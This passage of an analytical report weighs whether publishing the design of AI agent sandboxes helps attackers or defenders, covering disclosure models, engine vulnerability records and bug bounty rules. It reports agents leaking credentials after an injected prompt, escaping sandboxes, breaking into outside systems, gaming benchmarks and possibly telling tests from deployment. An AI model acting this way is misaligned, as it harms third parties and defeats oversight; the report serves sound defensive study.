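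Swire assumes in his model that a disclosure can help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse. Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that disclosure helps both equally under ideal conditions. He explained the argument in terms of software testing in a later paper.

Testers find the most obvious bugs first, and each later bug takes longer to find. If they fix every bug they find, then after *t* hours of testing the remaining bugs cause failures at a rate of about *K/t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was at the start. Doubling the testing time therefore halves the failure rate. For an attacker, each failure is a flaw to exploit, so *K/t* is also the rate at which attackers succeed.

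Anderson cites an estimate that hiding the source code of a mature system makes each bug 3 to 5 times harder to find. If the factor is 5, a bug that took ten minutes to find with the source code takes 50 minutes without it.

If the defenders tested with the source code and only the attackers lack it, secrecy cuts the attackers' success rate by a factor of λ, to *K*/(λ*t*). But if the defenders also had to test without the source code, their *t* hours achieved only as much as *t*/λ hours of open testing. More bugs remain, so an attacker with the source code would succeed at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. Attackers without it are slower by a factor of λ, so their success rate is *K*/*t*, the same as for an open system.

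So the answer depends largely on who does the testing. Anderson expected outside testing to dominate for large commercial products, because tens of thousands of people trying an early release soon outweigh a few dozen employees who can see the code. That is less plausible for AI sandboxes, which have many users but few who are looking for a way out. A vendor keeps most of the advantage of secrecy if its own staff, with full access to the design, do nearly all the useful testing, but loses some of it if independent researchers would find flaws that the staff miss. How much secrecy helps therefore depends on how good the vendor's internal review is, which outsiders can't easily check.

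### What breaks the symmetry

The result also requires that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson didn't think real systems meet these conditions. He presented the result as a way to identify which differences matter.

Delay is probably the most important difference. According to one study Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also put off installing updates, often for good reason, since an update can break something else. During these delays, a published flaw helps attackers more than defenders. The vendor of a hosted sandbox can shorten these delays a great deal, but only if it acts on the report. Anderson describes one vendor that spent its whole notice period arguing about which department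 was to blame.

The quality of testing matters as well as the quantity. Anderson argues that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders, such as competitors or research students who want the glory. This argument favours publishing the design, but only if such outsiders take an interest in it.

Bugs also tend to come in families. Banks protect the PINs for cash machines with special processors, and for about 20 years few people outside the payment industry paid these any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had postponed the discovery of the flaws without removing any of them. (The secret cipher in the MIFARE Classic travel card, later the subject of a Dutch court case, failed in a similar way once researchers had reconstructed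 it.)

Another asymmetry favours attackers whether or not the system is open. Anderson imagines software with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find roughly 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of the total, and will probably miss the one that the attacker found. If sandboxes are like this, inviting more reviewers doesn't help much, and it is better to expose less code to attack, as Firecracker does.

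### Does finding flaws use up the supply?

The case for outside review depends on each fix leaving fewer flaws for attackers to find. Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, questioned this in a 2004 paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* He studied databases of reported vulnerabilities and found that discovery was depleting the supply of flaws very slowly. Anderson reports that the data were even consistent with a constant rate of discovery, which would mean no visible depletion.

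Rescorla concluded that finding and disclosing flaws could do more harm than good if the supply of flaws is nearly endless. Fixing one flaw would then hardly make software safer, because attackers would find another. But announcing the flaw makes unpatched software trivial to attack.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter answered with better data on one operating system, OpenBSD. Their 2006 paper, *Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?*, covered 15 versions over seven and a half years. They traced each reported vulnerability to the version that introduced it, so they could separate flaws in old code from flaws in new code. They found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reported vulnerabilities fell in the code that was there from the start. But the rate fell slowly, and half of those vulnerabilities lasted at least 2.6 years.

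The two findings can be reconciled. Rescorla looked at many products, while the other finding comes from OpenBSD, a project with an unusually strong commitment to security, whose developers keep auditing old code. Depletion is probably real where people keep searching the same code, but it is hard to see where they don't or where developers keep adding new code.

For sandboxes, the answer is mixed. Anthropic appears to have switched from gVisor to Firecracker. If so, the switch replaced one set of possible flaws with another, and earlier reviews of the isolation layer lost much of their value. On the other hand, Rescorla was worried about harm from unfixed copies of the software. Once a vendor fixes its own hosted service, no unfixed copies remain there, but they do remain when the flaw is in a local sandbox or in an engine that other companies also use.

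### An illustrative calculation

The risk from a single flaw depends on how often attackers succeed in exploiting it and how long it lasts. Publishing the sandbox's design reduces that risk if the product of the two falls. Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for an AI vendor's sandbox.

Suppose that a secret design contains one serious flaw. Each month there is a 2% chance that an attacker finds and uses it, and the vendor takes 12 months to find and fix it. Publishing the design raises the monthly chance to 3%, because attackers know better where to look. Whether publication makes the sandbox safer overall depends on whether people who would help fix the flaw are also looking for it.

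| Illustrative case | Monthly chance of attack | Lifetime of flaw | Approximate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret design | 2% | 12 months | 24% |
| Published, and outsiders review it | 3% | 5 months | 15% |
| Published, but nobody reviews it | 3% | 12 months | 36% |

(Simple multiplication slightly overstates the risk. The exact probabilities of at least one attack are about 22%, 14% and 31%, so the order is the same.)

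The break-even point is 8 months, since 3% a month for 8 months is again 24%. This matches Anderson's ideal case, where publication makes the flaw one and a half times as easy to find for both attackers and defenders.

Publication helps less with a local sandbox, because it can't make users install updates faster. Suppose that, of the 12 months, the vendor takes six to find and fix the flaw and a typical user takes six more to install the update. If outside review halves the vendor's time, the flaw still lasts 9 months, and the risk rises from 24% to 27%. In a hosted sandbox with no installation delay, halving the 12 months to 6 would cut the risk to 18%.

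The example also shows why publishing a list of settings is unlikely to help much. Publication helps only if it leads someone to find a flaw and report it. Publishing how much memory a sandbox has is unlikely to do that, though it is also unlikely to raise the attack rate by half.

### What the comparison of five sandbox products adds

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also examined the public security record of their five sandbox products as of May 2026. Each product wraps an engine, the software that does the isolating. All five engines are open source, so only the wrapper and its settings can be kept secret, and an attacker who recognises the engine can read its code.

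The five engines had serious flaws despite being open. Over the previous 24 months, developers had published 11 vulnerabilities in them, compared with about 3,500 in the Linux kernel. The container engine had four, all of which could allow some form of escape. Firecracker had two, the first in its history that the researchers classed as published escapes from the virtual machine or its protective wrapper.

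Openness did let outsiders find some of the vulnerabilities. The researchers traced the origin of five vulnerabilities in two of the engines. An external audit by someone at Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, found the only one that could have allowed an escape to the host. The engine's developers had written an automated test for the affected component, but their public test system only checked that the test would compile and never ran it. Academics found at least one of the others.

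The engine libkrun shows that open code doesn't guarantee review. It had no published vulnerabilities, but the researchers found no automated search for bugs in its repository and no academic study of it. They left it out of their ranking because a count of zero could mean nobody had looked. The same caution applies to a closed hosted sandbox with no published vulnerabilities.

When a flaw became public through coordinated disclosure, a fix was usually available the same day (the median delay was about 0 days). The developers held back the announcement until the fix was ready, so the delay doesn't show how long they had known about the flaw. gVisor's developers instead released four fixes between 165 and 458 days before the vulnerabilities became public. Users who kept gVisor up to date were protected from these flaws before most attackers had heard of them, though an attacker who studied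 the public code changes could have learned of them early.

The larger delays were in the products.

| Product | Engine | How far behind the engine in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor | Not behind |
| Daytona | runc (container) | Up to date if installed as documented |
| microsandbox | libkrun | Updates every one to three months |
| E2B, run by the customer | Firecracker | Default version unchanged for 399 days |
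| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | Version unchanged for at least 471 days |
| E2B, run by the company | Firecracker | Not public |

The arrakis developers had missed 12 releases of their engine, including fixes for two serious vulnerabilities. Daytona, which uses the weakest type of isolation in the group, was up to date. A customer who knew only the isolation technology would have misjudged which product was better maintained.

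E2B's two entries show how secrecy hurts customers. Customers who run the software themselves can see that the default version is old and change it, but those who use the hosted service can't tell which version they are getting. It may be newer, and the researchers were right not to assume otherwise. Hiding a version number makes an attacker's job a little harder, but it helps most when the vendor is behind on its fixes, which is when customers have the most reason to want to know the version.

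The study compared only open engines, so it can't show whether a closed engine would have had more or fewer flaws. It also left out attacks between customers, which are the main worry for a large hosted service.

### Which facts can secrecy still protect?

A fact is worth hiding if it would help attackers, they can't easily learn it, and defenders don't need it. Many facts about a sandbox don't meet all three conditions.

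| Fact | Can a user learn it from inside? | What secrecy achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation technology, operating system, installed software | Usually, with standard commands | Very little |
| Exact version of the engine | Sometimes | Some delay, but it also hides late fixes |
| Addresses the sandbox may contact | Often | Little |
| Passwords and keys | Only if the vendor leaves them inside | Essential protection |
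| What triggers an alert | Rarely | Substantial protection |
| The vendor's network beyond the sandbox | In fragments | Slows an attacker who has already escaped |
| A flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed | Only by finding it | Time to prepare a fix |

Passwords and keys are the simplest case of what to keep secret. Publishing them helps no legitimate reader, and a vendor can easily replace them if they leak. When Willison masked the password in ChatGPT's settings, his readers could still see the design.

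Swire thought secrecy holds up best for monitoring. Someone who falls into a covered pit learns where it is, but someone who walks past a hidden camera may learn nothing, however often they return. He mentions the Zimmermann telegram of 1917. After decrypting it, the British made the leak appear to come from Mexico so that Germany would keep using the same codes. Similarly, a vendor can describe its isolation in public and keep its alert rules private. If it published the rules, the agents they are meant to catch could learn them too, since models learn from text on the web and many agents can search it. Swire adds that there may be other reasons to make surveillance more open, such as holding the people who run it accountable.

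The network beyond the sandbox resembles another of his examples, an electricity grid with several control centres. An attacker can probe one part of the grid but can't rehearse an attack on the whole, and so doesn't know how the rest will respond. Someone who escapes from a sandbox must likewise find their way around an unfamiliar system, and their mistakes may set off alarms. The names of internal servers therefore deserve more care than the Python version, even if neither is a flaw.

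Secrecy about an unfixed flaw differs from secrecy about the design because it should be temporary. Publishing the flaw helps attackers immediately, but it helps defenders only if they can act on it, for example by switching off a feature. The rules on coordinated disclosure should determine how long to wait before publishing.

### Obscurity as one layer

Adding obscurity to a system that is already strong is more reasonable than relying on it alone, which few security engineers would defend. *Security through obscurity*, published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, argues for adding it to firewalls. A determined intruder can work out a firewall's rules by probing it, but every probe gives an administrator another chance to notice. Hiding the rules slows the intruder, defeats some automated attacks and makes the rest easier to detect.

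*Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011) makes a more theoretical version of the case. Modern encryption relies on attackers having limited computing power. The paper proposes relying similarly on the logical complexity of programs, so that a defender could write a program that an attacker would find very hard to work out. It presents this as a tool that would be powerful if anyone managed to build it.

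There is also an economic argument for secrecy. AI agents can probe a system without getting bored, but their operators pay for every token, the unit of text by which AI companies charge. *Escaping the crowded echo chamber*, a personal blog post, argues that an obscure system may take an automated attacker so much time and money that it gives up. This is plausible for attackers who would be just as happy with another target, but much less so for someone who wants to get into one particular AI company.

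Attackers who probe a secret design can alert the vendor at the sandbox's outer boundary, where repeated attempts to reach forbidden addresses look suspicious. Inside the sandbox, probing usually doesn't stand out, because a curious user runs much the same commands as an agent fixing a bug. Hiding the internal details therefore gives the vendor little warning. It also creates extra work for attackers only once, because the first person to work out the design can publish it for everyone.

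Secrecy also does harm if it changes how the vendor behaves. A vendor that relies on attackers not knowing its design may put off a review or leave a key where it expects nobody to look. Customers may lack facts they need, such as the six extra addresses that Pluto Security found in Claude Managed Agents.

Some measures avoid these drawbacks. For example, Anthropic could have removed the debugging labels that made AprilNEA's work easier, and customers would have lost nothing they use. That would have caused some delay, but probably not much, since Claude helps users reverse-engineer Anthropic's software.

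## Who gains and who loses when the design is published?

Customers usually gain when somebody publishes how a sandbox is built, and the vendor's losses are mostly commercial. Attackers gain most from unfixed flaws, which few of the write-ups contain. Nobody appears to have traced an attack to a published description of an agent sandbox, although such a link would be hard to detect. AI agents can now read the write-ups too, which matters mainly for facts they could not discover by inspecting the sandbox from inside.

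### Users deciding what to trust to an agent

A user who gives an agent access to files needs to know how much damage the agent could do by mistake or under an attacker's control. Asking the user to approve each action is a weak safeguard, so in practice the sandbox is often what limits the damage. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

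In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like routine instructions. Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack, because the request seemed to come from the user. People can't judge this risk unless they know where those limits are.

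Most vendors publish little about their sandboxes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, collected public information on 30 widely used agents, including eight safety-related items for each, one of which was sandboxing. The researchers found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the index's *Further Details* reports substantive comments on only four agents. A blank entry doesn't mean that the agent lacks a sandbox, and the total doesn't show how often sandboxing was the missing item. The researchers relied on published material and did not test the agents, so a user who looks inside a sandbox can supply facts that the index could not.

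Willison often complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. When Anthropic published a detailed account of its sandboxes in May 2026, he praised it and decided to try the company's open-source sandbox tool properly. He is only one user, and an unusually expert one. Most people will never read such an account, so they benefit mainly if reviewers read it for them.

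### Companies whose security staff cannot see inside

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. When some of them evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that confines the agent also blocks the monitoring software, which can detect only a single opaque process. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

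When the design is published, these teams can learn about the gap in their monitoring before they install the product, although publication doesn't close it. They can then restrict which folders the agent may use or decide that logs are not enough. A company that has to prove it monitors every computer may decide against the product altogether.

Knowing the isolation technology also helps a company respond to security news. In April 2026 E2B announced that Copy Fail, a newly published flaw in the Linux kernel, did not affect its sandboxes, which run on Firecracker. A customer who knows whether a vendor uses containers or microVMs can start working out the risk before the vendor makes an announcement. (E2B's announcement was also an advertisement, since it contrasted its product with containers.)

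Buyers have trouble checking what vendors tell them. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an assessment of 100 agents by the AI Risk Quadrant project. The project found no independent verification for 83% of the defences vendors claimed, and isolation was among the hardest to verify. It recommends that companies require documented and tested sandboxing before they buy.

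The 83% figure partly reflects how little evidence is public, because the project counts only public evidence as independent verification. A vendor that shows customers a confidential audit gets no credit for it. By the same standard, a careful published write-up by an outsider could verify a claim that now counts as unverified. The project's lead, Eugene Neelou, adds that coding agents and agents that operate a computer have the weakest defences and often bypass procurement, because employees sign up for them on their own. Those companies may have nobody checking the agents' defences.

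### Independent researchers

A researcher has to know how a sandbox is built before testing it properly. *Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox* had to map the layers first. Someone who starts with that map can spend the time on the parts most likely to fail.

Anthropic reports that gVisor, the kernel's own filters and the software that runs its virtual machines have all been dependable, but that a proxy it had written itself failed. This suggests that custom software is more likely to be the weak part of a sandbox. Outsiders can already read gVisor's code, so a description of a vendor's custom software is more useful than the name of the isolation technology, both to researchers and to attackers.

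Researchers also gain money and reputation, mostly from flaws. Willison describes a flaw in ChatGPT's web previews that could have exposed other users' private data, for which OpenAI paid the finders $5,000. He thought this was a bit cheap. (The flaw was in a browser sandbox, not the kind that runs an agent's code.)

Security companies can also use a finding to attract customers. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security startup AIR found a flaw in the widely used Vercel Sandbox that could have let an agent send data to addresses outside the approved list. Anyone who relies on such a list would want to know about the flaw. But AIR also benefits if companies worry about their agents, which is a reason to give its technical evidence more weight than its description of the danger.

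### The vendor

The vendor benefits mainly because outsiders find flaws its own staff missed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project could run an attacker's code before Claude Code asked the developer whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed these three by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before processing the project's settings.

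These cases show the value of outside research, but not necessarily of published designs. Anthropic doesn't say whether the people who reported the flaws had used a published write-up. They may have found the flaws by studying the product alone.

The vendor loses control over when people learn about its design, and may have to answer questions from worried customers. Vendors don't seem to think that disclosing architecture and configuration is dangerous in itself. OpenAI has published some of the settings it uses for Codex internally, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, November 2026) describes how the company's local sandbox works on Macs, Linux and Windows. But OpenAI could check those descriptions first and leave out whatever it wanted. A user who publishes without asking gives the vendor no chance to do that, and may not recognise which details matter.

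### Commercial harm and security harm

Publication causes security harm if it makes a boundary easier to cross or an intruder harder to detect. It causes commercial harm if the vendor loses sales, the element of surprise or a lead over its rivals. Both can be serious for the vendor, but customers have much more reason to care about security harm.

AprilNEA's discovery of Antspace, an unannounced hosting platform, is a fairly clear case of commercial harm. It may have spoiled a product launch and given rivals, including AprilNEA's own team, more time to respond. Attackers learned almost nothing from it about escaping the sandbox. At most, they learned the name of another system they might want to attack.

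Competitors could also copy the technical design, but the benefit to them is probably limited. AprilNEA observed that nearly all the web-based coding agents the team had looked at ran on Firecracker, so using it gave Anthropic little advantage to lose. E2B has explained on its blog how it saves disk space when running thousands of Firecracker microVMs. A rival might still learn from how Anthropic starts sessions quickly, though there is no public evidence that one has.

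The accidental release of Claude Code's source code in March 2026 could have caused both kinds of harm, because it revealed unannounced features that were useful to competitors and let attackers search the permission checks on more than 40 tools for gaps. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic denied a security breach and said no customer data had been exposed, but this doesn't settle whether the code would help somebody attack the product later. Anthropic had the code removed from the sites that hosted it, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies, so removal could not undo either harm.

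The kind of content doesn't always determine the kind of harm. An employee's name is business information, but an attacker could use it to write a more convincing email, and Anthropic's exercise showed that such an email can work. Publishing an outdated version number, which is configuration, may cause only embarrassment if the vendor has already applied the relevant fixes separately.

Vendors have an incentive to present commercial harm as security harm, because security sounds like a better reason for silence. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the information would let an attacker do that they couldn't do before. A list of the actions that trigger an alert would let an attacker avoid those actions, but it is hard to think of anything new they could do with information about Antspace.

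### What attackers gain

A detailed description of a sandbox could let an attacker practice breaking out of it. If they know the operating system, the isolation software and its version, and the main settings, they can build a similar sandbox on their own computer and test attacks there. Exact details matter a lot because an attack that works on one version may fail on the next.

An attacker could use the published design to build a copy of the sandbox, but the copy would lack the vendor's internal servers and monitoring. The attacker could also collect most of the same details by opening an account, so a write-up mainly saves them time.

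A published design saves an attacker less work when an AI agent can explore the sandbox for them. The agent may also be able to carry out some of the attack. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, thinks that even a freely downloadable model from 2025 could break out of the sandboxes in most networks if somebody built the right tools around it. If they are right, vendors should worry more about flaws in their sandboxes than about published descriptions of them.

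The known incidents also point to other causes. OpenAI agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved a previously unknown vulnerability and an access point that another company's customer had left open, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The lack of attacks traced to a published design is weak evidence that publication is safe. Investigators can often reconstruct what an attacker did, but they rarely know what the attacker read beforehand. Companies also don't report every incident. Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that outside investigators keep finding more traces of AI agents on public websites. People are still discovering incidents, so they can hardly have established all the causes.

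### The public

People who never use an agent can still be harmed when one escapes its sandbox, so they have an interest in knowing whether sandboxes work. They probably need incident reports more than design descriptions. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) discusses a case in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki. OpenAI apparently knew about it many months before the public did, and a published list of a sandbox's software and settings would not have revealed it.

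In another case, checking the configuration could have helped. Anthropic told Claude in some cybersecurity tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Claude treated real organisations' systems as part of the exercise and broke into some of them. Willison reports that Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which something similar happened, the earliest in April 2026.

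Someone checking the sandbox from inside could have discovered that the internet was reachable. But ordinary users can't get into a company's test sandboxes, so they write about the products they use, where the public interest is smaller. Outside evaluators with access to the tests are better able to catch this kind of mistake.

### When AI agents read the write-up

A published description may reach the agents that the sandbox is meant to contain. This makes little difference for most of the facts in these write-ups, because an agent can run the same commands the writer ran and get more recent results.

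Agents already examine their sandboxes during ordinary work. In August 2026 Willison asked Claude, running in Claude Code on the web, to test another company's sandbox product. When the product wouldn't start, Claude noted that it was running inside Firecracker, recorded the kernel version, number of processors and amount of memory, and explained that this setup couldn't run another virtual machine inside it. It ran the tests on GitHub's servers instead. Willison had not asked for a description of the sandbox, but Claude needed one to work out what had gone wrong. The kernel version matched the one AprilNEA had published five months earlier, so Claude would have learned nothing new from that post. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) also expects agents to probe their containers.

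Publishing a sandbox's design can also reveal facts that an agent can't see from inside, such as the vendor's alert rules or how the sandbox differs from the real product. Suppose a company tests agents in a sandbox that looks like its commercial product. If somebody published a reliable way to tell the two apart, an agent could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. The sandbox would still contain the agent, but the test results would no longer show how it normally behaves.

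Some evidence suggests that agents would use published details of how they are tested and monitored. Anthropic reports that a Claude model, without being asked to, worked out which benchmark it was taking and used this to decrypt the answers. But it did so without a write-up of the sandbox, and no documented case shows an agent using one to evade monitoring. Write-ups by users contain few of these details because users can't see them. The risk comes mainly from disclosures by employees and evaluators who know how the tests work.

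A working exploit poses a further risk that a description of the sandbox's memory limits does not, because the text may affect an agent that reads it. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the malicious prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The prompt could have worked as an attack on those agents, so the staff added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would show up if an agent picked up the message.

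Green worries about this sort of text spreading. Agents in separate sandboxes have left instructions for each other in a place they could all reach, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. He argues that personal agents could pass on malicious instructions in the same way through email and shared documents. This would be a worm, an attack that spreads itself from one system to the next. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, although Green had not seen this happen outside tests.

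A month earlier, Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* had called for more sharing. The company, which makes open tools for training and testing agents, gave a model a task that should have been impossible without internet access. In one run, the model reached the internet anyway and found the answer. This was reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Prime Intellect points out that reward hacks are not classic security vulnerabilities, so people often learn about them only by watching an agent. It wants "a broad exchange within the community" so that everyone can strengthen their tests quickly.

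The case supports its argument. Another developer, Meridian Labs, made similar fixes to its own testing tools. Prime Intellect also warned evaluators, including METR and AISI, before it published. It reported related vulnerabilities it found in other software, and says all of them have since been fixed. If it had kept the finding to itself, other organisations might have gone on trusting tests that an agent could cheat on.

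Green's and Prime Intellect's positions are largely compatible. Green's post relies on what companies and outside investigators have published, and he doesn't argue for secrecy. His concern is agents that will act on what they read, while Prime Intellect has in mind people who will repair their systems. An author can help those people without endangering the agents by explaining a weakness and leaving out the text that triggers it. Full public exchange still has a drawback for testing, because future models may learn a reward hack from the explanation. This drawback is small once everyone has fixed the weakness, but larger for anyone still using an old version of the tools.

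### How the effects differ by content

In the table below, E marks entries supported by at least one documented case, and A marks entries supported only by argument. The entries for flaws and exploits depend heavily on whether the vendor has released a fix.

| | Architecture | Configuration | Business information | Flaw | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Gain (E) | Gain (A) | Little effect (A) | Gain after a fix (E) | Loss before a fix (A) |
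| Companies that buy agents | Gain (E) | Gain (E) | Little effect (A) | Gain after a fix (E) | Loss before a fix (A) |
| Researchers | Gain (A) | Gain (A) | Little effect (A) | Gain (E) | Gain, because they can check the finding (A) |
| Vendor | Mixed (A) | Mixed (A) | Loss (E) | Gain if told first (E) | Loss before a fix (A) |
| Competitors | Some gain (A) | Little effect (A) | Gain (A) | Some gain (E) | Little effect (A) |
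| Attackers | Little gain (A) | Some gain (A) | Little gain, except from staff names (A) | Gain before a fix (A) | Large gain before a fix (A) |
| Public | Little effect (A) | Some gain (A) | Little effect (A) | Gain after a fix (A) | Loss before a fix (A) |

An E doesn't mean anyone has measured the size of the effect. The vendor's loss from business information, for example, is based on the Claude Code leak, which revealed Anthropic's plans but may not have cost it any sales. The competitors' gain from a flaw is based on E2B's use of Copy Fail to promote its product.

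All the entries for attackers rest on arguments, some much stronger than others. We need little evidence to believe that a working exploit helps attackers while the flaw remains open, but more to believe that knowing a sandbox's memory limit helps them. The record is also likely to be biased towards the gains from publishing, because researchers and vendors publicise the flaws they find and fix, while an attacker who learned something useful from a blog post has reason to keep quiet.

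## What do bug bounty rules reward, exclude and forbid?

Bug bounty programmes pay for flaws, so a write-up that only describes a sandbox's design will usually earn nothing. The rules are less clear about whether its author has to wait for the vendor's permission to publish, and whether the vendor's promise not to sue covers them. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their rules for people who find flaws, so several of the most important clauses are hard to apply to someone who hasn't found one.

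### OpenAI treats running code as a feature

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023. A day later, Fortune (2023) counted 14 vulnerabilities and an average payment of $1,287.50, though most rewards were between $200 and $300. OpenAI had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities through this programme by the time it added a second in March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

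The most important clause for sandboxes, which ruled out a reward for Figueroa, puts running code inside the sandbox out of scope and requires proof of any escape. The version Willison copied in November 2024 describes two signs, besides the old kernel date, that a researcher is still inside: the account running the commands is called "sandbox", and no other user has any processes running.

"Out of scope" can mean only that a company won't pay for a finding, or that it also forbids the research. Anthropic, for example, won't pay for denial-of-service attacks (overloading a system until it stops working) and forbids researchers to carry them out. OpenAI's clause only means that it won't pay for reports of something every user can already do.

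OpenAI's rules are stricter about real flaws. In 2023 it required researchers to keep details confidential until it authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Researchers who made threats or attempted extortion would lose their safe harbor. In its later policy on assigning identification numbers to flaws, OpenAI (2025) asks researchers not to publicise a vulnerability while it works on a fix, and promises to agree a timeline with them afterwards.

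According to Programmer DD's blog post *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, the 2023 rules also barred researchers from accessing or using OpenAI's confidential data, and required those who came across any to stop, report it and delete their copies. The post is a second-hand summary, so the exact wording may differ.

The second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, covers problems that could cause harm even if they don't count as security vulnerabilities. For example, OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of attacks that hijack a victim's agent if the attacks work at least half the time. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500, and the programme follows the security bounty's rules, with some additions.

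One category in OpenAI's new programme could affect people who write about sandboxes. It covers "vulnerabilities that expose other OpenAI proprietary information", where "other" means anything besides how its models reason. The announcement doesn't define proprietary information, which would presumably include a customer list but might not include the name of an internal server.

### Anthropic's promise covers people who look for flaws

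On 7 May 2026, Anthropic replaced its disclosure policy with a public bug bounty on HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes for vendors. Under the new rules, Anthropic generally presumes that researchers who follow its guidelines are acting in good faith, though it keeps the final decision.

Several of the guidelines are hard to reconcile with writing about a sandbox:

- Researchers must be testing "for the sole purpose of identifying or discovering a potential vulnerability", or a sign of one, and reporting it to Anthropic.
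- They must avoid accessing information stored on Anthropic's systems, except by accident.
- They may not "exfiltrate, download, or otherwise retain any data that you collect."
- They may not tell anyone else about a vulnerability, or even that it exists, until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can.

Anthropic adds that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. It refers researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines but sets no deadline for its own written confirmation. It does set deadlines for other companies. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts these from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

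In its safe harbor, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to research and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy. It doesn't promise to leave their accounts open, so a researcher who follows every rule could still worry about losing access to Claude. HackerOne's record lists the earlier policy as protected by its "Gold Standard" safe harbor. For the new programme, that field and the one for HackerOne's AI safe harbor are blank, possibly only because nobody filled them in.

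To earn a reward, a researcher must provide a working proof of concept that shows the flaw is real. Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by AI, which matters here because several people who published sandbox write-ups had Claude or ChatGPT do much of the exploring. A report that only leads Anthropic to describe a security risk in its documentation may earn $100.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic excludes some behaviour it regards as intended. Claude Code has a mode in which it can edit any file in the working folder without asking. If other software on the computer then runs one of those files, Anthropic considers that the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on. OpenAI's rules describe exploring the ChatGPT sandbox as an intended feature, but the main text of Anthropic's rules has no similar clause for hosted sandboxes, such as the one used by Claude Code on the web.

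### How the rules apply to a write-up with no flaw

*Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox* is a good test case because it reported no flaw. Suppose somebody did the same work today under Anthropic's current rules.

The write-up would almost certainly earn no bounty, since there is no vulnerability for a proof of concept to demonstrate. The $100 payment is possible but unlikely, because the documentation has to describe a security risk and the author found none. Pluto Security's findings would have had a better chance, since some concerned gaps in Anthropic's documentation.

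The author probably wouldn't have to wait for permission to publish either. Anthropic's restriction applies to "a discovered vulnerability", and the name of the isolation technology isn't one. But Anthropic alone decides whether a vulnerability exists, so an author who knows little about security may publish a setting that looks harmless and later learn that Anthropic considers it a flaw. They can email Anthropic to ask whether their research fits the policy, but the policy sets no deadline for an answer.

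Sending the write-up to the bounty programme first could make the author's position worse. Submitting a report suggests that it may contain a vulnerability, which makes it harder to argue that the restriction on publishing doesn't apply. If Anthropic closes the report as a duplicate, the author gets no money, and the rules don't exempt duplicates from needing written confirmation. A cautious author might therefore wait months to publish something the rules didn't cover.

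Legal protection is the least certain part. The author wanted to know what kept a prompt injection away from the rest of Anthropic's systems, which is close to security research but differs from looking for a vulnerability to report. Someone who explores out of curiosity, to write a blog post or to learn about a competitor has an even weaker claim to a "sole purpose" of finding flaws.

Read literally, the ban on keeping data would also prevent anyone from keeping the notes they need for a write-up about a sandbox, which consists largely of data collected there, such as settings and lines from the kernel log. Anthropic probably meant customers' data, because the surrounding clauses mention privacy and other users' accounts. But the rule covers "any data", and the company alone decides who qualifies for safe harbor.

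The bounty rules set conditions for a reward and for a promise not to sue. Someone who doesn't meet them gets neither, but that doesn't mean the rules forbid the write-up. Whether that person has broken the terms of service or the law is a separate question.

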